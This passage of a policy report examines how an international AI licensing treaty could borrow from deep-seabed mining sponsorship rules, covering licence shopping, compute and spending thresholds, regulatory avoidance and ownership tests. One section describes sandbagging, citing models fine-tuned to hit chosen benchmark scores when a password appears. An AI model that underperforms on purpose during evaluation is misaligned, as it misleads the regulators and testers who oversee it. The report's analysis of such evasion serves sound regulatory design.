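Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the Seabed Authority controls access to them on behalf of all. A company that wants to explore an area signs a contract with the Authority and gets exclusive rights there. A state that belongs to the convention must also sponsor the company and make the convention's rules enforceable against it under the state's own law.

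Every company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Either state can stop the project by refusing. In practice, the control requirement has been easier to meet than it sounds. For example, Nauru was the only sponsor of Nauru Ocean Resources, even after that firm became a subsidiary of a Canadian business, The Metals Company.

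An AI agency modelled on the Seabed Authority would sign a contract with each covered developer, and one or two states would sponsor the developer. Every developer would face the same issuer and the same conditions, so none could seek a more lenient regulator in another member state. But the agency would have nothing to offer developers. The Seabed Authority can grant a mining area because its members agreed that no state owns the seabed. An AI developer trains on chips that it owns or rents, so it needs no such grant. Members would have to make the contract necessary, for example by forbidding their data centres to serve a developer without one.

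Speed is another problem. The Authority was founded in 1994 and still has no final rules for commercial mining. Developers release new models every few months, so a body that worked at the Authority's pace would set conditions for systems already out of use.

### What the sponsor must do

In 2010 Nauru asked the International Seabed Authority to seek legal advice on how far a state is responsible for a company it sponsors. Nauru and Tonga had each sponsored a commercial firm and then asked the Authority to defer the firms' applications, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2011). The question went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Chamber answered unanimously in its first decision, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011).

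In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the ITLOS judges held that a sponsoring state owes due diligence, which means it must use adequate means and its best efforts to make its company obey the rules, but does not guarantee that the company will. The standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. The state must pass laws and back them with administrative measures, which may include active supervision. Signing an agreement with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders could not rely on it against the state or easily check its terms.

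A sponsoring state is liable for damage by its company only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The judges refused to presume the causal link, so the claimant has to prove it. If a similar rule had covered the July attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to show that a competent American regulator would have prevented it, which would be hard for a kind of incident with no precedent. When the sponsoring state has been diligent and the company cannot pay in full, nobody covers the rest, and the Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. Victims of nuclear accidents are better off because they can at least claim on the operator's compulsory insurance.

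The judges also held that poorer sponsoring states have the same general duties as richer ones. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones and obtain their sponsorship in the hope of lighter regulation. The judges warned against "sponsoring States 'of convenience'", a phrase that echoes the flags of convenience under which many shipowners register their vessels. The main exception was the duty to take precautions under scientific uncertainty, which may be stricter for states with greater capabilities.

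An AI treaty would need the same principle, because a small country with cheap electricity might well want to host a developer it could not supervise. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would help such a country meet the common standard without lowering it. The advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but the International Seabed Authority (2011) recorded that its Assembly welcomed it.

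### The Metals Company's American permit

The rules on sponsors apply only to states that have joined the convention. The United States never joined, and it claims the right under a 1980 law to license its own citizens to mine in international waters. In early 2025, while the Authority's mining rules were stalled, The Metals Company shifted its efforts to this American route, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) recounts. Its American subsidiary applies to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits.

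President Trump ordered NOAA in April 2025 to speed up its reviews, and in January 2026 the agency began to accept a single application for both an exploration licence and a mining permit. TMC's first filing covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Its combined application covers about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. NOAA found in April that the application met the legal requirements for the review to proceed. In May the agency certified a separate application to explore another area, which allowed it to start an environmental review. NOAA had not granted a licence, despite the headline in Investing News Network.

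On 30 September two conservation groups sued over the certification of an exploration application. They complain in Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA released none of the relevant documents to the public, including studies of the proposed work's effects. NOAA had planned to decide by the end of October whether to certify the combined application, and The Metals Company now expects an answer by mid-December. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that certification would lead to an environmental impact statement and another round of public comments, although Marine Technology News's *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) makes it sound like the final step. As of late November, the company has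 no American permit to mine. In the spring it hoped to complete the process by the end of March 2027.

The company used an American subsidiary to come under another legal system, without moving its ships or finding a different part of the ocean. A developer refused a licence under an AI treaty could try the same thing, and the United States would be a more natural home for it than for a mining company, because several of the leading laboratories are already there. A treaty without the United States would not cover much of frontier AI development from the start.

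Delay seems to have mattered at least as much as strictness. The American process formally requires applicants to show that they have the money, equipment and expertise, and opponents can go to court. But NOAA's independence is doubtful. Erik Noble, a NOAA official, told an industry conference that the agency's mandate includes facilitating commercial activity, and promised a first mining permit within 12 months, according to amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a post in a pro-mining newsletter. The nuclear convention, by contrast, requires states to separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

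Members of the convention still have some leverage, because the convention bars them from recognizing rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The Metals Company says it is looking for processing plants, whether existing ones overseas or new ones in the United States. If members refused to process or buy the metal, the American permit would be worth less. Trager and colleagues would apply similar pressure to AI products, though a model is much harder to turn away than a shipload of metal.

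### Which state should license the developer

Several members of a treaty may have a claim to license the same developer. Suppose Aster Labs is incorporated in Singapore, has its managers and researchers in Canada, trains its models in a rented data centre in Norway, and sells them mainly in Germany.

| Possible licensing state | What its regulator could do | How Aster Labs could get away |
|---|---|---|
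| Singapore (incorporation) | Act against the legal entity | Form a new company elsewhere |
| Canada (seat) | Question managers and inspect internal models | Move its managers and researchers |
| Norway (training site) | Inspect the chips and stop a run | Rent another data centre |
| Germany (market) | Block sales | Sell elsewhere, or keep the model in-house |

Incorporation gives a clear answer, because anyone can look it up in a register, but the company may have nothing in the country except a postal address. Bank regulators learned the danger of this from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Its main companies were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it largely from London, and no single regulator supervised the whole. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering large-scale fraud. The European Union later required a bank's head office to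 be in the same member state as its registered office. An AI treaty could require the same of developers, in which case Aster Labs would have to reincorporate in Canada or move its management to Singapore.

The country where a developer has its seat is probably the best one to license it. Most of what a regulator needs to examine is there, including the people who decide on new training runs and the staff who know what the internal models can do. Moving these people to another country is slow, and some will refuse to go. The seat can be hard to identify, though. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California, and a firm whose executives work from four countries may have no obvious seat. The treaty would need a tie-breaker, such as the country where the most research staff work, and someone to rule on disputes.

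The state where a training run takes place is better suited to enforcing licences than to issuing them. Officials in Norway can count chips but would learn little about how Aster Labs vets its staff in Canada, and the company's next training run might take place in Iceland. Norway could instead require data centres to check that a customer holds a valid licence from its seat state, which is how the data centre rule of Trager and colleagues would work.

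Germany has a strong political claim to issue the licence, since its citizens use the models, and the EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there. But if every market issued its own developer licence, Aster Labs might need dozens, with conflicting conditions. A market-based licence would also not cover any model the company never sold. German regulators could instead refuse sales to unlicensed developers, as Macron has proposed for companies that reject the Paris declaration.

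That leaves the question of whether Singapore should have a say. Under the seabed rule, the state of nationality and the controlling state would both have to sponsor the company. The Chamber held that joint sponsors are normally each liable for all the damage, so both have a reason to watch the company. But joint sponsorship gives each state a veto, and each may assume that the other is watching. The two states can also give conflicting orders. If the United States gave a company licensed by Canada an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June, the order could keep Canadian inspectors away from the models they were supposed to check. A treaty that required two sponsors would need to exempt inspectors from such orders, and even then one state should take the lead.

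The treaty must also deal with a developer that no state will license. Under the seabed mining regime, states may refuse to sponsor a company, and a company without a sponsor cannot get a contract. For AI, a refusal would have the same effect only if every member had to bar its data centres from serving unlicensed developers. Otherwise, if Canada refused Aster Labs a licence, the company could carry on in Norway.

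### Signs of licence shopping

A developer shops for a licence when it chooses its licensing state for leniency. The clearest sign would be a change on paper without a change in operations. If Aster Labs moved its registered office to a new country a month after Canada proposed a stricter condition, but left its researchers and chips where they were, leniency would be the likely explanation. A new subsidiary that applied soon after its parent withdrew an application elsewhere would be equally suspicious. But companies also move for cheap electricity, tax reasons or better access to staff, so a move alone is weak evidence of licence shopping.

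Reviewers could also examine the licensing states. A country with several licensed developers and only a handful of inspectors may be attracting developers with lenient reviews, particularly if it advertises quick approval or earns large fees. Refusal statistics would be of limited help because Belfield counts only five to ten companies at the frontier. A regulator that has approved its only two applicants may be careless or may have had two good applicants. Reviewers would have to read the files and judge whether another member would have accepted the same evidence.

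They could do this only if members reported every refusal, withdrawal and revocation to one another. Export control groups already have a similar rule, a "no undercut" policy that, as Trager and colleagues describe it, makes it hard for a buyer to shop around for a willing exporter. Under an AI treaty, if a developer had been refused a licence in one state and applied in another, the second state would have to consult the first regulator and give written reasons if it decided differently. It could still grant the licence, because the first regulator might have been wrong or acting for political reasons.

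## Setting the criteria for who must hold a licence

A developer has to know whether it needs a licence for a training run before starting it. California's legislature faced a milder version of this problem when it wrote SB 53, and it ordered officials to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the officials must consider how early a developer can find out that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. Treaty drafters could apply the same criteria to any licensing test. They would also have to ask whether the test covers the companies that pose the danger, which simple tests tend to do badly.

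The main possible criteria for requiring a developer to hold a licence are the compute used for its models, its revenue, its spending on AI research, the chips it controls, what its models can do, and a regulator's decision to name it.

### Compute and revenue in existing laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started a training run and intends to pass that number. The count includes any compute the developer uses to refine the model after the main run. A "large frontier developer", which has the heaviest duties, must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

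New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

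Illinois adopted the same two numbers in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs in its definition of a "person", which lists companies, partnerships and other private bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A government laboratory therefore seems to fall outside the law, whatever it trains.

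The EU's AI Act applies to any provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of revenue. A provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

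Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal test. It would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

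| Rule | Compute condition | Money condition | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million (upper tier only) | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million (upper tier only) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million (upper tier only) | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
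| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| ARI's proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Proposal |

These rules cover disclosure, testing and safety plans, but none of them requires developers to get permission before training. A licensing treaty could not simply copy their wording. If it applied only to developers that had already trained a large model, a newcomer could train its first one without a licence. California's wording also covers training runs in progress, which is better, but a developer that needed permission would already have broken the law by then. The treaty would have to cover anyone who intends to start a large training run.

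ARI's spending condition creates a similar gap. Suppose a new company's first run costs 300 million dollars, spread evenly over three months. It would come under ARI's rule about a month into the run, when its spending reached 100 million dollars.

A test based on past models also needs an end date. SB 53's definition has none, so a company that trained one very large model in 2025 and then left the field still counts as a frontier developer. This does little harm in a disclosure law, because the company would have nothing new to disclose. Under a licensing regime, the company could face years of fees and inspections.

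Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because auditors already certify it, tax authorities collect the figures, and companies know roughly what they earned last year. But it is a very poor measure of danger. A supermarket chain would far exceed the 500 million dollar threshold, so the state laws use revenue only to sort developers that have already passed the compute test.

### Spending on AI research

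Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending threshold. It would cover any person or organization that spent more than one billion dollars on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research is covered if the developer intends to train advanced models on large and varied data, and intends or could foresee that the models will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person can. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording illustrative and would accept a different amount, or a test that counts only spending on compute.

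Aster Labs, a hypothetical developer that spends 700 million dollars a year, would need a licence if the threshold were 500 million dollars. Under the higher proposed threshold, it would need one only if the treaty also counted spending by companies under common control.

The sample wording leaves open what counts as spending. Suppose a developer buys chips for 1.5 billion dollars and expects to use them for five years. If the law counts the purchase, the developer exceeds the threshold in the year it buys the chips and may fall below it the next year. If the law counts depreciation, the chips add 300 million dollars a year and may never bring the developer over the threshold. A competitor renting the same chips would report a similar cost each year. Counting the chips' market rent for both companies would treat them alike.

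Developers sometimes get compute without paying cash, for example when a cloud company gives a start-up 800 million dollars of computing time in exchange for shares. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would let them make reasonable estimates of the cost based on market value, as accountants already do for assets with no clear price. It also recommends that developers file an itemized report that officials can audit and that justifies every estimate and exclusion.

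The paper would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data, so that the trigger does not discourage such work. This exclusion is sensible in principle but probably easy to abuse. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a developer close to needing a licence would be tempted to describe most of that training as safety work.

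Regulators could check the research costs a developer reports against its tax claims. Many countries give tax relief for research, so companies already add up these costs for the tax authorities and have a strong incentive to make the total large. Even allowing for different definitions, a developer that claimed relief on 1.2 billion dollars but reported 900 million to the licensing authority would need to explain the gap.

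### Chips owned or rented

A treaty could also require any organization that controls enough computing power for a frontier training run to hold a licence. President Biden's revoked executive order had a similar requirement, to report computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second or more. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

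This trigger scores well on early warning and outside checks. Chip makers know whom they sold to, cloud companies know who rents from them, and a large data centre is hard to hide from the local electricity company. A regulator could therefore identify a developer months before its first run without relying on the developer's own reports.

A test based on how many chips an organization owns also catches organizations that don't train frontier models. Cloud companies own many chips and may train nothing themselves, and a developer can use a large cluster entirely to answer customers' questions. Drafters could exempt capacity that an organization rents out, but regulators would then need records of every rental to check that no customer had assembled a frontier cluster from several suppliers. The chip test is more useful for finding developers than for legally defining who needs a licence.

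### Demonstrated capability

The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, favours this kind of relative definition because it keeps the category small as the technology improves. She wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop a definition based on capabilities that matter for the risks in question. ARI also wants the regulator to adopt a capability test, with CAISI's help, once a workable one exists.

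A model's capabilities are the criterion closest to what governments worry about, but they are hard to use as a trigger for a licence to train. Testers need a trained model, so the test again comes after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities, and this objection is stronger when finding one means the developer needs a licence.

A relative test can also exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it would be far behind the frontier and outside the definition. A treaty that used capability would need some fixed tests alongside the relative one, for abilities that remain dangerous however common they become.

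### Designation by a regulator

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also decide that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

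Designation is the only trigger that can deal with a developer nobody foresaw, but it is slow and the developer can contest it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designate financial companies other than banks for bank-style supervision. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost the company. The council released GE Capital after it sold most of its business, and by the end of 2018 it had also released AIG and Prudential, leaving no company designated.

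GE Capital's escape from designation could mean the system worked, since the company became less of a threat in order to escape. It could equally mean that a regulator with discretion comes under pressure until it stops using that discretion. Under an AI treaty the pressure would be worse, because the licensing state would often be deciding whether to designate its own national champion. Other members should at least be able to request a designation and get a reasoned answer.

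### Four organizations under four triggers

Four organizations illustrate the differences. OpenAI had revenue of more than ten billion dollars in 2025. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about three billion dollars by the spring of 2025 and said at its founding that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5. A group at ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss federal universities, released an open model called Apertus in September 2025.

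The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and the universities trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Developer | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Revenue above $500 million | A model above 10^26 FLOP | A model above 10^25 FLOP |
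|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Possibly | No known revenue | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Not on the estimate for Kimi K2.5 | Not on the estimate for Kimi K2.5 |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL | No | Yes for ETH Zurich, if public funding counts | No | No |

OpenAI passes every test, though a compute rule that counted only a developer's newest model might have missed it in summer 2025. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI had probably crossed that threshold with GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time of its release in February 2025, so a rule that counts any past model would still have covered the company.

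A weakness of the state laws is that Safe Superintelligence could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and still not be a large frontier developer, because it has nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the company if it spent, or planned to spend, a third of its known funding in one year. But the company is private, and outsiders cannot tell from public documents whether it meets that test.

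Moonshot is the hardest case. Its Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 but was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the figure for Apertus, which nobody places near the frontier. A compute threshold low enough to cover Moonshot would therefore also cover the Swiss universities that built Apertus. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which may have taken much more compute, and as a private company it publishes no accounts that would settle the first two columns. To be sure of including Moonshot, a treaty would need either a spending threshold well below a billion dollars, with access to the company's books, or a power to designate developers.

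A revenue test on its own produces an absurd result for ETH Zurich. The university's yearly income is well over a billion Swiss francs, but most of it comes from the government and almost none of it relates to training language models. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the original RAISE Act also excluded accredited universities engaged in academic research.

### Spending that never enters the accounts

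The phrase "plans to spend" in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording matters because frontier companies can grow from nothing to a billion dollars of spending in a single year. Without that phrase, every financial threshold would be based only on past figures.

A start-up might raise two billion dollars in January 2027, start training in June and sell its first product in the spring of 2028. Under a California-style test based on the previous year's revenue, it could not become a large developer until January 2029, because it would have had no revenue in 2026 or 2027. A test based on the previous year's research spending would cover it in January 2028, by which time its first training run could be over. A test that includes plans would cover it in January 2027.

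An auditor can confirm what a company spent but has no comparable way to confirm what its founders plan to spend. A founder who wanted to avoid the licence could keep the official budget at 950 million dollars, overshoot in the autumn, and blame rising prices. The developer would need a licence the following year, when its actual spending would count, but it would have had several months to finish a training run without one.

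Drafters could narrow the gap by counting commitments as well as plans. Frontier developers usually have to reserve chips well in advance, and an inspector can read a signed cloud contract and confirm it with the cloud company. The EU's two-week notification rule could be adapted to require a developer to notify its regulator within two weeks of signing any contract, or approving any budget, that took its expected spending over the threshold. Regulators could also check what the developer had told investors, since founders rarely understate their plans when raising money.

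The opposite mistake, licensing a company that then cancels its plans, costs little. The company would have filled in some forms for nothing.

### Thresholds that age

A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Chips get cheaper, so more organizations can afford a run of a given size, and training methods improve, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 chips for 100 days uses 72 million chip-hours, which would cost about 144 million dollars at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour. If later chips do five times as much work for the same money, the run would cost about 29 million dollars, which many ordinary companies could afford. Critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 objected that a compute threshold would come to cover such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that legislators responded by adding a condition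 that training must also have cost at least 100 million dollars. ARI's spending condition has a similar effect.

Nobody had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She regards the result as a tax on companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Her conclusion does not quite follow from the projection, because many of those 200 models will come from the same few developers, and some may well be dangerous. For licensing, the number of organizations above the threshold matters more than the number of models.

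The second kind of ageing is worse for safety because it lets capable models escape the licence requirement. A minimum cost does not fix this and can make it worse. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of under six million dollars for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that this figure left out the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. The full cost might still have been below 100 million dollars, but nobody outside the company knows.

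The paper recommends separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to require a licence, because a developer could stay under a single limit by changing how it gets its data. Data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. ARI and the upper tier of the state laws require both conditions, which protects smaller companies but lets a developer avoid coverage by staying under either limit. For a licence meant to prevent a catastrophe, an either/or test seems better, with thresholds high enough to exclude companies far from the frontier.

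Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to become outdated more slowly than one based on models. That is plausible, although inflation and the industry's growth will still change which companies a fixed dollar amount covers. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes a threshold designed to move. In 2023 she and two colleagues proposed registering models above a threshold set just beyond GPT-4, the largest model then available. They chose it because governments knew least about models above that level, and they did not claim that danger began there.

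### Staying just below the line

Some developers would fall below the threshold by accident and others on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies might do this deliberately under the AI Act. It uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. The paper sorts these tactics into three tiers, according to whether a company tries to stay outside the law altogether, fit into an exemption, or land in a less regulated category.

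The paper is mostly a list of predictions. The Act was new and, according to the paper, there was little documented avoidance to draw on, so it argues from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which changed the plants' genes without meeting the legal definition of genetic modification. Japan used an exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year. Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, then imported it with its rear seats in place so that customs would treat it as a passenger car.

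In the first tier, a company might put a person between the model and the customer and argue that the person, not the AI, made the decision. It might also keep its servers outside the EU. Neither trick would do much against a developer licence, which depends on what the organization spends or trains, not on how it delivers the product. The equivalent danger is in the definition of covered research. A developer could claim that it was building a narrow coding tool and not aiming for general ability, while training what was in substance a general model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording about a "foreseeable" aim would help here, because a regulator would not have to prove what the developer intended.

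The second tier concerns the Act's exemptions for scientific research and open-source release. Yew and colleagues worry that companies will relabel commercial work as research, or publish a model so incomplete or expensive to run that hardly anyone can use it. A licence to train could not contain a general research exemption, because almost every frontier training run is research. Any exemption would have to depend on who does the work and at what scale.

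Most of the third tier applies directly to licensing. A developer could pick the benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform in tests, known as sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and Claude to hit chosen scores on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password. They compare this behaviour with Volkswagen's software, which reduced its cars' emissions only during testing. A developer could also stay below a compute threshold by distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a small one, or by spreading a training run over so many machines that nobody can total the operations.

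*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes not counting the cost of free, openly available models that a developer builds on, because records are poor and anyone could have used the models. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own half-trained model, downloading it again and reporting only the cost of finishing it. To prevent this, the paper suggests counting any model that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

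Companies can also shift responsibility to one another. Under the AI Act the provider has the heaviest duties, so a firm that adapts a model may change only the prompts, which might not make it a provider, rather than retrain the model, which would. If developers needed a licence, companies would be tempted to hire contractors to do the training. If Aster Labs designed and paid for a run that a smaller firm carried out, each might claim that the other was the developer. The treaty should define the developer as the organization that directs and pays for the run, and could require the contractor to check that its client has a licence.

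Yew and colleagues would close some of these gaps with technical standards for counting operations and with independent assessments. They also accept that loopholes may be unavoidable in any written law. This is a good reason to let regulators designate individual developers, including one that has structured itself to stay 5% below the threshold, even if regulators seldom use that power.

### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

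Treaties are slow to amend. In 2004 the members of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability agreed to raise the operator's minimum liability to 700 million euros, but the change needed ratification and took effect only in January 2022. An AI threshold would be useless if it took that long to update.

Drafters can avoid this by putting the principle in the treaty and the numbers in an annex with a quicker amendment procedure. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, lets members change most of its technical rules by tacit acceptance. An amendment takes effect after a set period, usually two years, unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant fleet, object. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further by letting a majority bind members that voted against a change. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can adjust the agreed cuts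 in chemicals already on its lists by a two-thirds majority, and the adjustment binds everyone six months later.

Six months suits AI much better than two years, given the pace Epoch projects, but governments would have to accept more than they usually do. Congress might refuse to let a foreign majority decide which American companies need a licence, and American courts may be wary too. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were not law it could enforce, although those decisions were less formal than adjustments.

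A compromise would be to write limits into the treaty. Members might, for example, move the compute trigger by majority vote to anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the spending trigger to anywhere between 250 million and 2 billion dollars. Anything outside those ranges would need a full amendment. Each state would know, on joining, the strictest triggers that a majority vote could impose on it.

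Some existing laws provide ways to update the criteria. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, which stands unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and Illinois's state emergency management agency will do the same in yearly reports from 2029. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is a reasonable safeguard in a national statute, but in a treaty it would let any large member demand concessions every nine years in return for staying.

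Governments would vote on the thresholds with their own companies' interests in mind. A state whose leading developer had just crossed a threshold would look for technical reasons to raise it. Requiring independent experts to publish a recommendation before each vote would make this more embarrassing, though still possible. The treaty could also treat its thresholds as a minimum level of strictness, so that any member could license smaller developers on its own territory without waiting for the others.

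Lowering a threshold could also make training that had been lawful illegal overnight. The Illinois statute gives a company 90 days after it first becomes a large developer before its audit duty begins. A treaty could let newly covered developers finish runs they had already started, but not begin larger ones, while the regulator considers their applications.

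## Tracing ownership and control

A spending trigger applies to an organization, so a treaty has to define which companies count as one organization. Aster Holdings owns all of Aster Labs, the invented developer that spends 700 million dollars a year on AI research. The parent company also owns 45% of Borea Compute, which spends another 500 million dollars, and appoints three of Borea's five directors. If the trigger is one billion dollars a year, neither Aster Labs nor Borea needs a licence on its own, although together they spend 1.2 billion.

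California's SB 53 deals with such groups by adding a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning firms that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controller. The statute does not define "control" by a percentage. California's courts can settle the meaning for one state, but courts in different treaty members would interpret it differently, so the treaty would need its own test. Existing law offers several, which often give different results for the same company.

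### Majority ownership and the 50 Percent Rule

The simplest test is majority ownership. An official can apply it from a list of shareholders, and the company can do little to dispute the result. Aster Holdings owns all of Aster Labs but less than half of Borea, so the regulator would count 700 million dollars and the group would not need a licence.

When two developers each own half of a joint venture, a treaty threshold of "more than 50%" ownership would assign the venture to neither of them. A threshold of "50% or more" would assign it to both, which is better for safety because both can probably use what the venture builds.

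The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, keeps a list of blocked persons, whose property Americans must freeze. Under its 50 Percent Rule, the freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons directly or indirectly own a stake of 50% or more, even if the company is not on the list.

Suppose a blocked person, P, owns 50% of company Q, and Q owns 50% of company R. P's 50% stake is enough to block Q, and the rule then attributes Q's whole 50% stake in R to P, so R is blocked too. Yet P's share of R's profits is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the chain had two more companies, each half-owned by the one before, P's share of the last company's profits would be 0.5^4, or about 6%, and the rule would still cover that company. But if P owned 49% of Q and Q owned all of R, the rule would not cover R, even though P's share of its profits would be 49%.

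This makes little sense as a measure of who gets the money. It works better as a measure of power, because someone with half the votes at every step can at least block decisions throughout the chain.

Until August 2014, OFAC considered each blocked shareholder separately. It then began adding their stakes together, as Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes. A company is now blocked if two blocked persons each own 30% of it, because together they own 60%.

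An AI treaty would need a different rule about whose shares to add. OFAC can add strangers' shares together because it wants to freeze the property of all of them, but the combined stake of competing investors doesn't show who runs a developer. The treaty could add the shares of people who act together. If Aster's chief executive owned 6% of Borea, she and Aster Holdings would have 51%, and the regulator would count Borea under the ownership test too. British takeover rules already combine the votes of people "acting in concert", who must offer to buy the whole company once they reach 30%.

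Any fixed ownership threshold encourages owners to stay just below it, at 49% if the threshold is 50%. The Commerce Department adopted the Treasury's 50% threshold for export controls in 2025, but the Treasury has since become less willing to rely on it alone. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* explains that, under March 2026 guidance, companies should treat the threshold as a minimum and look "beyond legal formalities" at who really holds the property.

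### The power to appoint directors

British company law treats a company as a subsidiary if its parent holds most of the votes, is a shareholder that can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or controls most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders. The board test counts directors' votes, so a parent that can appoint two of five directors meets it if those two have more votes than the other three.

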